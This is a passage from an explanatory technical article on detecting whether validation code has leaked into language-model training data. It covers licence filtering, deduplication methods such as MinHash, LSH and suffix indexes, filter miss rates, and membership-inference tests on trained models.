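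Leaked code can end up in training data even if the original is soon taken down, because others can re-upload it. The crawler for The Stack v3 skipped forks with fewer than five stars, but this rule wouldn't catch a fresh upload of the same files under another name. The crawler took a single snapshot of each repository's main branch and finished in August 2025, so the dataset would miss code that was there only before or after the snapshot, though other datasets might include it.

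Finally, engineers send code to coding assistants. Business contracts usually rule out training on customers' code, whereas the terms for personal accounts often allow it unless the user opts out. Exposure depends on which account each engineer used, and one engineer with a personal account can send a provider large parts of a repository. This complicates comparisons between developers. If Cursor's engineers used other companies' models on the monorepo, as the staff of an AI code editor probably would, parts of it reached those companies' servers. The terms would determine whether any of it could be used for training, and outsiders can't check those terms from a loss figure.

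### Licences as a safeguard

Licences might prevent most of this, because private code is normally under full copyright and a developer who respects licences would not train on it even if it leaked. Public code under a *strong copyleft* licence, such as the GNU General Public License (GPL), offers a way to test this idea. These licences require anyone who distributes a derived program to release it under the same terms, so several makers of training datasets leave such code out.

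The Delft audit compared training datasets directly with strong-copyleft code. Katzy and colleagues identified 53 language models trained on whole source files, but could obtain only six of the training datasets. Seventeen of the models used custom datasets that their developers had never released. The researchers downloaded up to 10,000 strong-copyleft repositories per programming language and looked for byte-identical files in the six datasets. They also searched the files' opening comments for the names of copyleft licences.

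| Dataset | Selected for permissive licences | Files identical to a strong-copyleft file | Files with a strong-copyleft notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Stack v1 | Yes | 6.1% | 0.8% |
| RedPajama | Yes | 5.5% | 0.05% |
| GitHub-Code | No | 4.8% | 6.6% |
| CodeClippy | No | 11.2% | 4.0% |
| CodeParrot | No | 14.3% | 15.2% |
| The Pile | No | 22.8% | 4.6% |

In total, 38 million of 514 million files matched. The two datasets selected by licence have far fewer files with a copyleft notice than GitHub-Code, which was not selected by licence, but more identical files. Selecting by licence seems to remove files that have a copyleft notice and leave behind copies that have lost it.

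The overlap isn't necessarily a licence violation. A permissive licence such as MIT lets a GPL project include the code, so many of the matching files were probably permissive originally. This makes no difference for a validation set, because the same text is in both the training data and the validation set either way. The percentages are minimums, because the researchers sampled the copyleft code and counted only exact copies.

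The audit measures how much of the training data is copyleft code. A developer with a validation set needs the reverse, the share of the excluded code that is in the training data anyway, and Popescu provides an estimate. He downloaded about 10,000 Java repositories under strict copyleft licences and compared them with the Java files in The Stack v2, which is meant to exclude copyleft code. His collection came to roughly 3 million distinct files once he had removed generated files and internal duplicates:

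| Result of the comparison with The Stack v2 | Files | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | 0.90 million | 30% |
| Near duplicate | 0.80 million | 26% |
| No match | 1.33 million | 44% |

More than half of the files had a copy or near copy in a dataset whose makers had tried to leave such code out. The true share is probably somewhat lower, because Popescu tuned his search to miss as few duplicates as possible, accepting some false matches. He also chose the repositories with the most stars, and people copy popular code more often.

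Katzy and colleagues took account of these results when they built The Heap, which is meant to supply public code that models haven't seen. They collected only copyleft code, in 57 languages, on the theory that few developers would want to train on it. They also searched five open training datasets for exact and near duplicates of every file. The Heap keeps the matching files but flags them separately for each dataset, so a researcher testing a model trained on The Stack v2 can drop the files flagged for that dataset.

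This is better evidence than a company's statement that its code is private, but only for models trained on the datasets that were searched. The team left out The Pile and CodeClippy because their search strips comments by programming language, and those two datasets have missing or unreliable language labels. The search also compares whole files, so a copied function inside an otherwise new file can go undetected. And since The Heap is public, a developer could train on it, which would make the flags useless for that developer's model.

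The makers of AgentSeal, a tool that looks for public copies of test material, reached a similar conclusion about licences in a post on Hugging Face's forum. They examined the 731 public tasks of SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark that relies partly on copyleft licences to keep its tasks out of training data. For 234 tasks (32%), they found text from the reference solution in other public repositories. They had no dates for these copies, and some may be forks or come from people who ran the benchmark after its release. A direct search of a code index found overlap for only 12 tasks.

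The post is weaker evidence than the Delft work. It comes from the people promoting the tool, and one of its numbers looks wrong. The post reports that 76 of the benchmark's source repositories are probably in The Stack v2, but the whole benchmark draws on only 41. Its claims are careful, however, and it warns against treating the 32% as a contamination rate.

Licence filters may be even less effective against leaked private code than against copyleft code. Lozhkov and colleagues had no repository-level licence information for 96.93% of the repositories in The Stack v2. For these they ran a licence detector on files with names like `LICENSE` or `README` and applied the result to neighbouring files. If the detector found nothing, they classed the code as unlicensed and kept it. The Stack v3 follows the same rule. Companies rarely put a licence file in a repository they don't plan to distribute,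 so a leaked internal project would probably be classed as unlicensed and kept. A confidentiality notice at the top of each source file wouldn't change this, because the detector doesn't scan ordinary source files.

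## Searching the training data for copies

Licence filters let through so much copyleft code that a developer has to search the training data to find out whether it contains the validation code. Developers already run such searches to remove repeated text (*deduplication*) and copies of test questions (*decontamination*). The same tools work for validation code, and checking it takes less computation than deduplication, which has to compare every training document with every other one. To check a validation set, the developer can load fingerprints of the validation code into memory and read through the training data once.

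### Choosing a unit and normalising it

Comparing whole files takes the least compute, but engineers often copy less than a file. In *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models*, Riddell, Ni and Cohan (2024) searched two open training datasets for the reference solutions to programming benchmarks. Each solution was a single function, so if they had compared it with a whole training file, the rest of the file would have obscured a match. They therefore compared each solution with a window of the same length, which they slid along the training files one character at a time.

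Training data also contains code in forms other than files. Microsoft AI has about 1.26 trillion tokens of files from public GitHub, 1.19 trillion tokens of pull requests and 4.5 trillion tokens of commits, which are records of changes. It writes each commit as a patch, either in git's diff format, where every added line starts with a plus sign, or as search-and-replace instructions. If someone committed a library file to a public repository, the training data may hold the code as both a file and a patch, and a comparison of whole files would find only the file. Microsoft AI deduplicates all three datasets but doesn't explain how it compares a validation file with a patch.

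Normalising removes differences that shouldn't matter. Katzy and colleagues strip whitespace and comments, so that a missing licence notice doesn't hide a copy. Riddell and colleagues also used Dolos, a plagiarism detector for programming courses, which turns each program into a syntax tree and ignores names and indentation. One benchmark function checks whether all items in a list are different, and Dolos matched it to `is_simple`, a function that makes the same check on a graph. Their similarity scores were 93 out of 100 on syntax but only 79 on characters.

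Normalising can also hide copies. Riddell and colleagues found a nearly verbatim but mostly commented-out copy of another benchmark solution. Its character similarity was 91, but its Dolos score was 0 because comments are not part of the syntax tree. A search that strips comments would also miss it. Riddell and colleagues took the higher of the two scores for each pair, which is sensible when a missed copy is worse than a false alarm.

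### Hashing for exact copies

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fixed-length number, and identical texts always get identical numbers. The developer hashes every validation file, then hashes each training file and checks whether the result is among the validation hashes. With MD5, a common hash function, the hashes of 100,000 validation files take up 1.6 megabytes of memory. Accidental matches are not a concern, because among 794 billion different documents, the chance that any two share an MD5 hash is about one in a quadrillion.

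Microsoft AI had 794 billion web pages at this stage. It lowercased them, trimmed the whitespace and removed pages with the same MD5 hash, which left 423 billion. For code it uses a longer hash, SHA-512. *Olmo 3* (2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a model with public training data, explains that hashing is technically redundant before a near-duplicate search, which would also find exact copies. The institute hashes first anyway because this makes the whole process much faster.

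Hashing misses near-copies because changing one character gives an unrelated hash. A copied file with a new copyright year in its header counts as new.

### Matching runs of tokens

A search for shared runs of tokens, called *n-grams*, can find a copy even after a single edit. The developer lists every run of $n$ consecutive tokens in the validation code and looks for these runs in the training data. Short runs such as `for i in range(len(` are common in unrelated code, while an edit is more likely to break a longer run. If each token has an independent 5% chance of being changed, a run of 13 tokens survives with probability $0.95^{13} \approx 0.51$ and a run of 20 with probability 0.36. Renaming a variable that occurs on every line may leave no run of 13 tokens intact.

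Developers have not agreed on how long a matching string must be to count as a copy. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) lists the decontamination methods that nine model releases disclosed. The lengths range from 10 tokens for DeepSeek-R1 to 20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and 13 is the most common. For GPT-4, OpenAI searched for matching strings of 50 characters.

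Microsoft AI applies "fuzzy" matching on 20-grams, with a similarity threshold of 80%, to all its training sources. It doesn't define similarity. If it means the Jaccard similarity of the two sets of 20-grams, the filter can miss a copy with only two changed tokens. A 300-token function has 281 runs of 20 tokens, and changing one token away from the ends alters 20 of them. Two such changes, far apart, leave 241 shared runs out of 321, a similarity of 0.75, which is below the threshold. With runs of three tokens, the same two changes would leave a similarity of 0.96, so the same threshold would catch the copy.

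### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

Calculating the Jaccard similarity of every pair of files would take far too long, so developers estimate it. *MinHash* replaces each file with a short signature. A hash function gives each fragment a number that looks random but is always the same for that fragment. MinHash applies this function to every fragment in a file and keeps only the smallest result.

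To see why this works, pool the fragments of two files, $A$ and $B$. Every fragment in the pool is equally likely to have the smallest number. If that fragment occurs in both files, both files keep the same minimum. If it occurs in only one of them, the minimums differ. The probability that the minimums agree is therefore the Jaccard similarity, $s$:

$$P(\min A = \min B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = s$$

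Repeating this with many hash functions produces a signature, and the share of positions where two signatures agree estimates $s$. With $k$ functions the standard error is $\sqrt{s(1-s)/k}$, or 0.04 for 100 functions and a similarity of 0.8.

Comparing every pair of signatures would still be too slow. *Locality-sensitive hashing* (LSH) avoids it by comparing only files that are likely to match. Cut each signature into $b$ bands of $r$ numbers, and treat two files as candidates if they agree on every number in at least one band. The probability of becoming candidates follows from $s$:

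- One number agrees with probability $s$, so a whole band agrees with probability $s^r$.
- A band fails to agree with probability $1 - s^r$.
- All $b$ bands fail with probability $(1 - s^r)^b$, because the hash functions are independent.

$$P(\text{candidate}) = 1 - (1 - s^r)^b$$

For a signature of 100 numbers in 20 bands of 5, this gives:

| Jaccard similarity | Probability of detection |
|---|---|
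| 0.8 | 0.9996 |
| 0.7 | 0.975 |
| 0.6 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 |
| 0.4 | 0.19 |
| 0.2 | 0.006 |
| 0.1 | 0.0002 |

The probability climbs most steeply near $(1/b)^{1/r}$, which is 0.55 here. Developers can set this point well below their target similarity, then calculate the exact similarity of each candidate pair. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, uses 16 bands of 4, so the steep part is near 0.5. Its pipeline calculates the true Jaccard similarity of each candidate pair and keeps only pairs of 0.8 or more. The exact check removes false positives but can't recover pairs that LSH missed.

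### Small copies inside large files

Jaccard similarity works poorly for finding validation code that was copied into a much larger training file. Suppose someone pasted all of a 200-fragment validation file into a training file that now has 2,000 fragments. The files share 200 fragments out of 2,000, so their similarity is 0.1, and the search above would find the copy only about 0.02% of the time, even though the model trained on every line of the validation file.

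*Asymmetric Minwise Hashing* (2014) gives the example of plagiarism detection, where it usually doesn't matter whether the copied text came from a large document or a small one. The better measure for such cases is *containment*, the share of one file's fragments that also occur in the other:

$$t = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

Here $A$ is the validation file, and $t$ is 1 for the pasted file however long the training file is. *LSH Ensemble* (2016) gives the conversion between the two measures. If the validation file has $q$ fragments and the training file has $x$, then

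$$s = \frac{t}{x/q + 1 - t}$$

With $x/q = 10$ and $t = 1$, this gives 0.1 again. If someone pasted only half of the validation file, the similarity would be 0.048.

Tuning LSH to find similarities of 0.1 would leave the developer comparing nearly everything again. With 50 bands of one number each, LSH would find the pasted file 99.5% of the time. But it would also return as candidates 92% of the pairs that share only 5% of their fragments, and a great many unrelated files in the same language share that much.

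Cutting the training files into overlapping windows of 200 fragments, with a new window starting every 100 fragments, works better. In the worst case, the pasted file straddles two windows, each of which covers 150 of its 200 fragments. Its similarity to each window is then 150 out of 250, or 0.6, and LSH has an 80% chance of finding each one instead of 0.02%. This roughly doubles the amount of text to hash.

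For a validation set, an even simpler method is to measure containment directly. A 50-megabyte codebase has at most about 50 million distinct seven-character fragments, and a table of their hashes takes 400 megabytes. The developer can keep the table in memory, read the training data once, and count how many fragments of each validation file appear in each training file.

Counting fragments also has a drawback, because two files can share many fragments without sharing any passage. In *FindMyText*, Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026) address this by checking the order of the fragments. They hash every run of $k$ words and keep the smallest hash in each window of $w$ consecutive hashes as a fingerprint. This technique, *winnowing*, guarantees that any shared run of at least $k + w - 1$ words produces a common fingerprint. They then look for chains of fingerprints that occur in the same order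 and at nearly the same spacing in both texts.

To test the method, they took passages of about half a page from a training corpus, edited them and mixed them with unrelated text. The decoys were documents they had reordered or paraphrased until no long passage matched. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a real copy above a decoy, so guessing scores 0.5. Chains scored 0.999 on all three corpora, MinHash with LSH scored between 0.28 and 0.69, and a plain count of shared fingerprints scored between 0.36 and 0.83. The decoys were deliberately hard, so MinHash would do better on ordinary data. All the text was English prose, and code might be harder because of its repeated idioms and renamed variables.

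### Full-text indexes

A developer who expects to run many searches can index the training data once. The usual structure is a *suffix array*, which lists the starting position of every suffix (the text from that position to the end) in alphabetical order. For the text `x=x+1`, counting positions from 0 and using the standard computer ordering of characters, the sorted suffixes are `+1` (position 3), `1` (4), `=x+1` (1), `x+1` (2) and `x=x+1` (0). Suffixes that start the same way are always next to each other, so the two places where `x` occurs are the last two entries. A program finds a string by repeatedly halving the part of the list left to search, which takes about 43 steps for ten trillion characters.

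The drawback of suffix arrays is their size. Infini-gram, a search engine built on them, covers 12 terabytes of text with an index about six times as large. *Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cuts this to 0.44 times the size of the text with an *FM-index*, a structure that biologists use to search genomes. For each suffix in the sorted list, the FM-index stores the character just before it. These characters compress well, and a program can search them by working backwards from the last character of the query. The index keeps only every 32nd entry of the suffix array, and the program recalculates the rest when needed.

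The index saves space but is slower to search. A query of up to 10 characters took under 0.4 seconds, but a query of 1,000 characters took 25 seconds on a 17-terabyte dataset. A 50-megabyte codebase contains roughly eight million 50-character strings if one starts at every word, and searching for them one after another at a second each would take about three months. The index is more useful for spot checks, such as looking up a few hundred distinctive lines from the validation code.

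Xu and colleagues used their index to check benchmarks. They cut each test question into overlapping strings of 50 characters and calculated the share that occurred anywhere in the corpus. They called a question clean if the share was below 20% and dirty if it was 80% or more. This measures containment against the whole corpus, so it avoids the problem of large files. But it counts only exact, case-sensitive matches, so a copied function would look clean if one variable in every 50 characters were renamed.

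### Embedding search

Semantic duplicates share too little text for these methods to detect. To find them, a developer embeds each passage as a vector, a list of numbers, and measures the *cosine similarity* of two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. Passages with a similar meaning get a high score even if they share no words.

Spiesberger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's training data by embedding all of its fine-tuning data and a 1% sample of its pretraining data, about 260 gigabytes in total, and taking the closest matches for each benchmark item. A high similarity score did not guarantee a duplicate. Among the closest 0.1% of matches, 60% to 85% of those with a cosine similarity above 0.8 were duplicates, compared with almost none of those below 0.35. The researchers therefore had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judge each pair, and compared its verdicts with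 their own on 190 pairs. The model recognised at least 96% of the pairs that posed the same task. When the training example posed a broader task that included the benchmark item, it missed 30% of the pairs for CodeForces, a set of competition problems, and 17% for MBPP. It wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of the non-duplicates.

Embedding search is a poor way to find copied passages. In the test by Olsen and colleagues, it ranked almost every paraphrased decoy above every real copy, because the decoys were closer in meaning to the original document. A developer who wants to find both copied passages and passages with similar meaning needs text matching as well as embedding search.

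### Settings in use

Most developers combine several methods. The three pipelines below belong to Microsoft AI and two open projects.

| Pipeline | Exact copies | Near copies | Further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft AI | MD5 for web pages, SHA-512 for code | MinHash LSH at 0.8; 20-gram fuzzy matching at 80% | Embeddings from Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, to thin out semantic duplicates |
| Olmo 3 | Hash of the content | MinHash, then exact Jaccard similarity | A suffix array, to cut out passages that recur across the data |
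| The Heap | SHA-256 without comments and whitespace | MinHash LSH at 0.7, with 128 hash functions and seven-character fragments | None |

Microsoft AI runs its filters on each source separately and then across all sources before training. If the same document occurs in two sources, the company keeps the copy from the source that ranks higher on a fixed list. A developer could protect validation code by putting it at the top of such a list, so that the filters remove every training document close to a validation file.

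Microsoft AI reports that its methods remove a significant number of leaked test examples but calls them "imperfect", and gives this as its reason for building private tests. Private tests are much less likely to have leaked because they haven't been posted on GitHub hundreds of times, as some public tests have.

### How much the filters miss

In an early study of code, Riddell and colleagues searched The Stack v1, which had already gone through a string-matching filter for the MBPP and HumanEval benchmarks. They still found a perfect match, by characters or by syntax, for 20.8% of the 500 MBPP solutions and 18.9% of the 164 HumanEval solutions. Lowering the cut-off to include every match with a score above 80 raises the shares to 50.8% and 63.4%. Many of these solutions are a few lines long, so some of the matches were probably written independently, like the `is_simple` function.

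The search method also affects the result for the same training data. Xu and colleagues searched The Pile for the wording of MBPP and HumanEval questions and found no contaminated ones. Riddell and colleagues searched it for the code of the answers and found perfect matches for 3.6% of the MBPP solutions and 12.2% of the HumanEval ones. Both results can be right because the searches looked for different things.

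The search of the Olmo 3 data turned up much more. Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the CodeForces test problems and for every MBPP problem, although the Olmo team had decontaminated the data. They then ran the published filters of several developers on the duplicate pairs they had confirmed:

| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
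| GPT-4: 50-character strings | 6.52% | 0.27% |
| GPT-3: 13-grams | 6.09% | 0.10% |
| Olmo 3: full pipeline | 5.83% | 0.10% |
| Claude Opus 4.5: full pipeline | 0.78% | 0.04% |
| MinHash at 0.8, with 13-gram containment | 0.09% | 0.00% |
| Code-clone detection | Not run | 0.21% |
| Code embeddings at 0.8 | Not run | 0.20% |
| All filters together | 10.87% | 0.57% |

These numbers describe only pairs that had survived Olmo's own filters, so the easiest duplicates were already gone. The researchers also defined duplicates broadly, including training examples that solve a more general problem. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs, the two problems had different statements but the same algorithm. One MBPP problem, for example, asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any part of a string. Its counted duplicate was a standard exercise on the largest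 sum in a list, a match that no text filter could be expected to find.

About 176 of the 1,150 CodeForces pairs (15.3%) were nearly word-for-word restatements. All the filters together removed 125 pairs, so even if all of those were restatements, the filters missed more than a quarter of the restatements.

MBPP consists of beginners' exercises, such as reversing the vowels in a string, and many solutions to them are online. Production code should have far fewer semantic duplicates, except for small utility functions. Semantic duplicates raised benchmark scores in the researchers' training experiments, but they matter less for loss, which depends on the exact text. For a validation set, the filters' failure to catch nearly verbatim copies is therefore more worrying than their failure to catch shared algorithms.

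Mistakes in applying a filter can do more damage than a badly chosen threshold. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in one of Olmo 3's fine-tuning datasets. Any of the methods above would have caught them. The error was found only because the training data is public, and the Olmo team has since fixed it.

### False alarms from licence headers and boilerplate

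Licence headers can make unrelated files look like duplicates and can also hide real copies. Suppose two unrelated files each have 10 fragments of code under the same 80-fragment licence notice. They share 80 fragments out of 100, a similarity of 0.8, and most filters would flag them as duplicates. If two files instead contain the same 40 fragments of code under different 80-fragment notices, they share 40 fragments out of 200, a similarity of 0.2, and LSH would almost certainly miss the copy. Stripping comments solves both problems but risks removing commented-out code.

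Boilerplate causes more trouble for n-gram searches because a single shared run of tokens can trigger a match. A rule that flagged every validation file sharing a 13-token run with the training data would flag every file with a standard Apache or MIT notice, and many files that share only their opening imports. Requiring a minimum share of matching runs helps, as does ignoring runs that occur in thousands of unrelated files.

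Some false alarms remain even with such rules. *QVAC Genesis III* (2026), a report on a synthetic training dataset, flagged a document if at least 60% of a test answer or 40% of a test passage overlapped with it. All 190 of the matches it found with SQuAD, a reading test, turned out to be false when checked. For Xu and colleagues, only 1% to 3% of dirty questions were false alarms, depending on the corpus, and most of these were very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?"

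A boilerplate match is not entirely a false positive, because licence notices in the validation set lower the measured loss. It is better to delete such text from the validation set than to argue about whether it counts as a leak.

Filtering the training data can also reduce the overlap. Microsoft AI drops GitHub files in folders such as `node_modules` and `build`, along with files whose names show that a program generated them. This would leave fewer copies of a company's vendored JavaScript libraries in the training data, although the same libraries also appear in ordinary folders and in their own repositories.

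### Cost at trillions of tokens

The methods differ enormously in cost:

| Search | Text searched | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Riddell and colleagues, sliding window with edit distance | Python files in The Stack, for the MBPP solutions | 520,000 CPU-hours (estimate) |
| Olsen and colleagues, index of winnowed fingerprints | 171 million web pages | About 570 CPU-hours |
| Xu and colleagues, FM-index | 46 terabytes | 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual processors |
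| Xu and colleagues, FM-index | 1 petabyte (all of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web) | 1,200 machine-days (estimate) |
| Spiesberger and colleagues, embeddings | 260 gigabytes | About 2 days on 8 H100 GPUs |

Riddell and colleagues could not run the full search and covered only 60 gigabytes of the Python files. Sliding a window over everything is infeasible for a modern training set, but a large developer could use the other methods. Microsoft AI's main training run used 30 trillion tokens, or about 120 terabytes at four bytes per token. At the speed Xu and colleagues achieved, indexing this would take 130 machine-days, or two days on 65 machines. Embedding it at the speed of Spiesberger and colleagues would take about 177,000 GPU-hours, or 22 hours on the 8,000 GPUs that Microsoft AI used for pretraining. A smaller embedding model would need much less time.

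Compute is therefore a weak excuse for reporting loss on private code without describing a search for copies. Measuring the containment of every validation file would take less compute than building an index, because it needs only one pass over the training data, which the developer has to read several times anyway.

Outsiders can run these searches only when the training data is public. In *INFUSER* (2026), researchers fine-tuning an Olmo 3 model could use MinHash, at a threshold of 0.8, to check their development set against the 2.15 million examples the model had already trained on. Cursor could not do this for DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 or GLM-5, because their developers have released the weights but not the training data.

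## Testing the trained model for signs of the code

Outsiders can examine a trained model even if its developer keeps the training data secret. Cursor, for example, could download DeepSeek V3.2 and compute the probability it assigns to each token of the monorepo. *Membership inference* means guessing from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. Researchers call these tests "attacks" because the field grew out of work on privacy.

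### Thresholds on the loss

The simplest test is to calculate each file's average loss per token and flag the files below some cut-off, because a model tends to have a lower loss on text it trained on. This test makes mistakes because loss also depends on how predictable a file is. It can flag automatically generated settings that the model never saw, and it can miss a table of measured constants that the model did train on.

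Calibrated tests correct for this by estimating how hard each file is. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Training Data Detection in AI Coders*, describe several versions. One divides the log-probability by the size of the file after ordinary zlib compression. Another subtracts the log-probability that a smaller reference model $R$ gives to the same file $x$:

$$s(x) = \log p_M(x) - \log p_R(x)$$

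Here $M$ is the model under test and each $\log p$ is an average per token, so $s$ is the reference model's loss minus $M$'s loss. A third version uses no reference model and instead subtracts the average log-probability that $M$ gives to slightly altered copies of the file.

With invented losses in nats per token, the reference version works like this:

| File | Loss, model under test | Loss, reference model | Score |
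|---|---|---|---|
| Generated settings | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Web request handler | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
| Script in an in-house language | 1.60 | 1.62 | 0.02 |

A plain threshold would flag the settings file first, while the reference test would flag the request handler. But the handler would also score high if the tested model were simply better at web code. The earlier comparison of MAI-Base-1 with other models on YOLO is an informal version of the reference test and has the same weakness.

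### A test on Java files

*The Poisoned Chalice* (Koohestani, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, compared the plain loss test with *Polarized Augment Calibration* (PAC). PAC measures the gap between a file's best-predicted and worst-predicted tokens, then subtracts the average gap of five copies made by randomly swapping 30% of the file's tokens.

The tests used about 12,500 Java files from The Heap, which flags files that have copies in open training datasets. The models were Mellum-4B, built for completing code in an editor, StarCoder2-3B, trained on The Stack v2, and SmolLM3-3B, a general language model. The table gives the *AUC*, the probability that a test ranks a random file seen in training above a random unseen one. Random guessing scores 0.5.

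| Model | Loss, exact copies | Loss, near copies | PAC, exact copies | PAC, near copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mellum-4B | 0.629 | 0.626 | 0.712 | 0.679 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 0.622 | 0.629 | 0.662 | 0.661 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.579 | 0.578 |

These results are weak for judging individual files. At Koohestani's chosen cut-off, PAC caught 51% of Mellum's exact copies, but the reported precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 19% of the unseen files. For StarCoder2, it caught 52% and wrongly flagged about 27%.

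Large files were even harder to classify. On StarCoder2, the plain loss test had an AUC of 0.689 for files of about 1,100 to 1,900 characters, but only 0.520 for files above 6,800 characters. PAC did better on the largest files, with an AUC of 0.630. It did best on files made up mostly of letters and digits, which tend to have many names and comments.

The tests caught near copies almost as well as exact ones, and Koohestani suggests that minor refactoring does not remove the traces of training. Another explanation is that files with copies elsewhere on GitHub are probably more conventional than files without any, so a model might predict them better even if it had trained on neither group. The labels are also imperfect, because "unseen" means only that The Heap's search found no copy in particular datasets. SmolLM3 may have trained on some of the "unseen" files from other sources, which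 would partly explain its low scores.

### Testing a whole codebase at once

A developer with a validation set mostly wants to know about the set as a whole, which should be easier than judging each file. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, propose a test of this kind called CoDeC:

1. Calculate the average log-probability of a sample from the dataset on its own.
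2. Put another random sample from the same dataset in front of it and calculate the average again, ignoring the first ten tokens.
3. Repeat for every sample. The score is the percentage of samples that became *less* probable with the extra context.

An added example of a dataset's style and vocabulary should help a model that has not trained on that dataset. A model that has trained on it has already learned the style, and the extra text may disrupt what it has memorised. On 13 models with known training data, CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for plain loss and 0.896 for the zlib version. These figures are for whole datasets, so they are not comparable with the Delft figures for single files.

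Zawalski and colleagues treat a score above 80% as a warning sign of contamination and a score below 60% as no evidence of it. Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but very varied ones reached 60%, because seeing a random example from a varied dataset does little to help the model predict the next one. They therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset and looking for an outlier.

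The method seems well suited to a monorepo, whose files share names and conventions that should help a model that has never seen them. It needs only 1,000 samples, with two passes through the model for each, so Cursor could have run it on all three of its candidates with much less compute than it used to measure the loss.

There are four difficulties, though:

- A score for the whole codebase can hide a partial leak. If 20% of unseen samples and all seen samples became less probable with context, a codebase with a tenth of its samples in the training data would score about 28%, which looks clean.
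- A high score does not prove that the model trained on the dataset. After Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned a model on MMLU questions, it also scored high on MMLU questions it hadn't seen. A company that publishes some of its projects might get a raised score on its private ones for the same reason.
- Heavy duplication lowers the score. A thousand nearly identical samples score low whether or not the model trained on them, so the examiner should deduplicate the codebase first.
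- Post-training can break the test. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, which Zawalski and colleagues attribute to heavy optimisation for chat and reasoning. Cursor probably measured a post-trained version of Kimi K2.5, so a high score for that model might mean nothing.

### Rewriting the code

*SrDetection* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) relies on the fact that renaming a program's functions and variables doesn't change what the program does. A language model writes ten renamed versions of each code sample, and the test flags the sample if the original has a lower perplexity than all ten. When the examiner can see only the tested model's output, a second form of the test gives that model the start of each version and checks how closely its continuation matches the real one.

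To test the method, Li and colleagues took programming problems from APPS, a public benchmark, and continued training two models on half of them, mixed with web text. The table shows how often each test correctly distinguished the problems used in training from the held-out ones. Min-K%++ is an older method that focuses on the least expected tokens.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, 1 pass | Qwen2.5-7B, 5 passes | Llama-3.1-8B, 1 pass | Llama-3.1-8B, 5 passes |
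|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain perplexity | 50.9% | 50.4% | 50.3% | 50.7% |
| Min-K%++ | 54.3% | 78.6% | 55.9% | 60.3% |
| SrDetection, with probabilities | 75.0% | 90.5% | 70.0% | 84.5% |
| SrDetection, output only | 54.6% | 81.9% | 51.6% | 78.6% |

The comparison favors SrDetection because, before the extra training, Li and colleagues removed every problem whose original version was already easier than its rewrites. They did this to exclude problems the models might have seen before, but it also excluded every problem that would have caused a false alarm at the outset. The older tests may also have had poor cut-offs. The perplexity cut-off for Qwen2.5-7B was about 21.7 after one pass, while the example file's perplexity was about 1.9.

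False alarms look like a serious problem outside this experiment. If an unseen original were no more natural than its ten rewrites, it would come first one time in 11, or 9% of the time. The true rate is probably higher because programmers usually choose sensible names. Li and colleagues report that SrDetection flagged more than 90% of BigCodeBench for most of the models they tested, and they suggest that it reveals leaks that searches for copied text miss. But the output-only version flagged 50% of BigCodeBench for Code Llama 7B, which Meta released in August 2023, before BigCodeBench came out in June 2024. Unless half of the benchmark's tasks were already public in nearly the same form, many of those flags must be wrong.

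Private code could also cause the opposite error. If a company's code uses `cfg`, the rewriting model may well substitute `config`, which most models assign a higher probability. The tested model could then find the rewrite easier to predict than the original, even if it had trained on the original.

*Has My Code Been Stolen for Model Training?* (Khan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) adjusts for difficulty in another way. Its method, Natural-DaCoDe, measures how predictable a piece of code is (its "naturalness") and how well the tested model completes it. A classifier then uses both measurements to predict whether the model was trained on the code. Good performance on unnatural code is more suspicious than good performance on natural code.

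They tested the method on ChatGPT, Claude and two code-completion models they trained themselves, and report that it improved average accuracy by 61.78% over earlier methods. This is presumably a relative improvement, since a gain of 62 percentage points would mean the earlier methods did worse than guessing. The results for the two models they trained are more convincing, because OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so any labels for ChatGPT and Claude would have to be inferred.

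### Tokens predicted with near certainty

A developer can also watch for memorisation while its own model trains. Microsoft AI holds out a validation set for each of its data sources and compares the loss on it at two points in pretraining. It then calculates how much of the improvement came from tokens that the model predicted with near certainty, meaning a loss below 0.01, or a probability above 99% if the loss is in nats.

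Suppose the loss on one source falls from 0.60 to 0.50 nats per token, and near-certain tokens account for 0.06 of the drop, a share of 60%. On another source with the same drop, they might account for only 0.01, or 10%. Microsoft AI limits how often it repeats sources with a high share in the next phase of training, because a high share suggests memorisation or "highly repeated structure".

Microsoft AI describes this as a way to set training limits, not as a leak test for private code, and publishes no values. A developer could calculate the same share for its private code but would need a baseline, because code is full of closing brackets, imports and licence notices that a good model predicts with near certainty even in files it has never seen. Near certainty about an arbitrary project number or an odd internal name would be much more suspicious. Outsiders can use this method only if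 the developer releases checkpoints saved during training.

### Detecting the date instead of the training data

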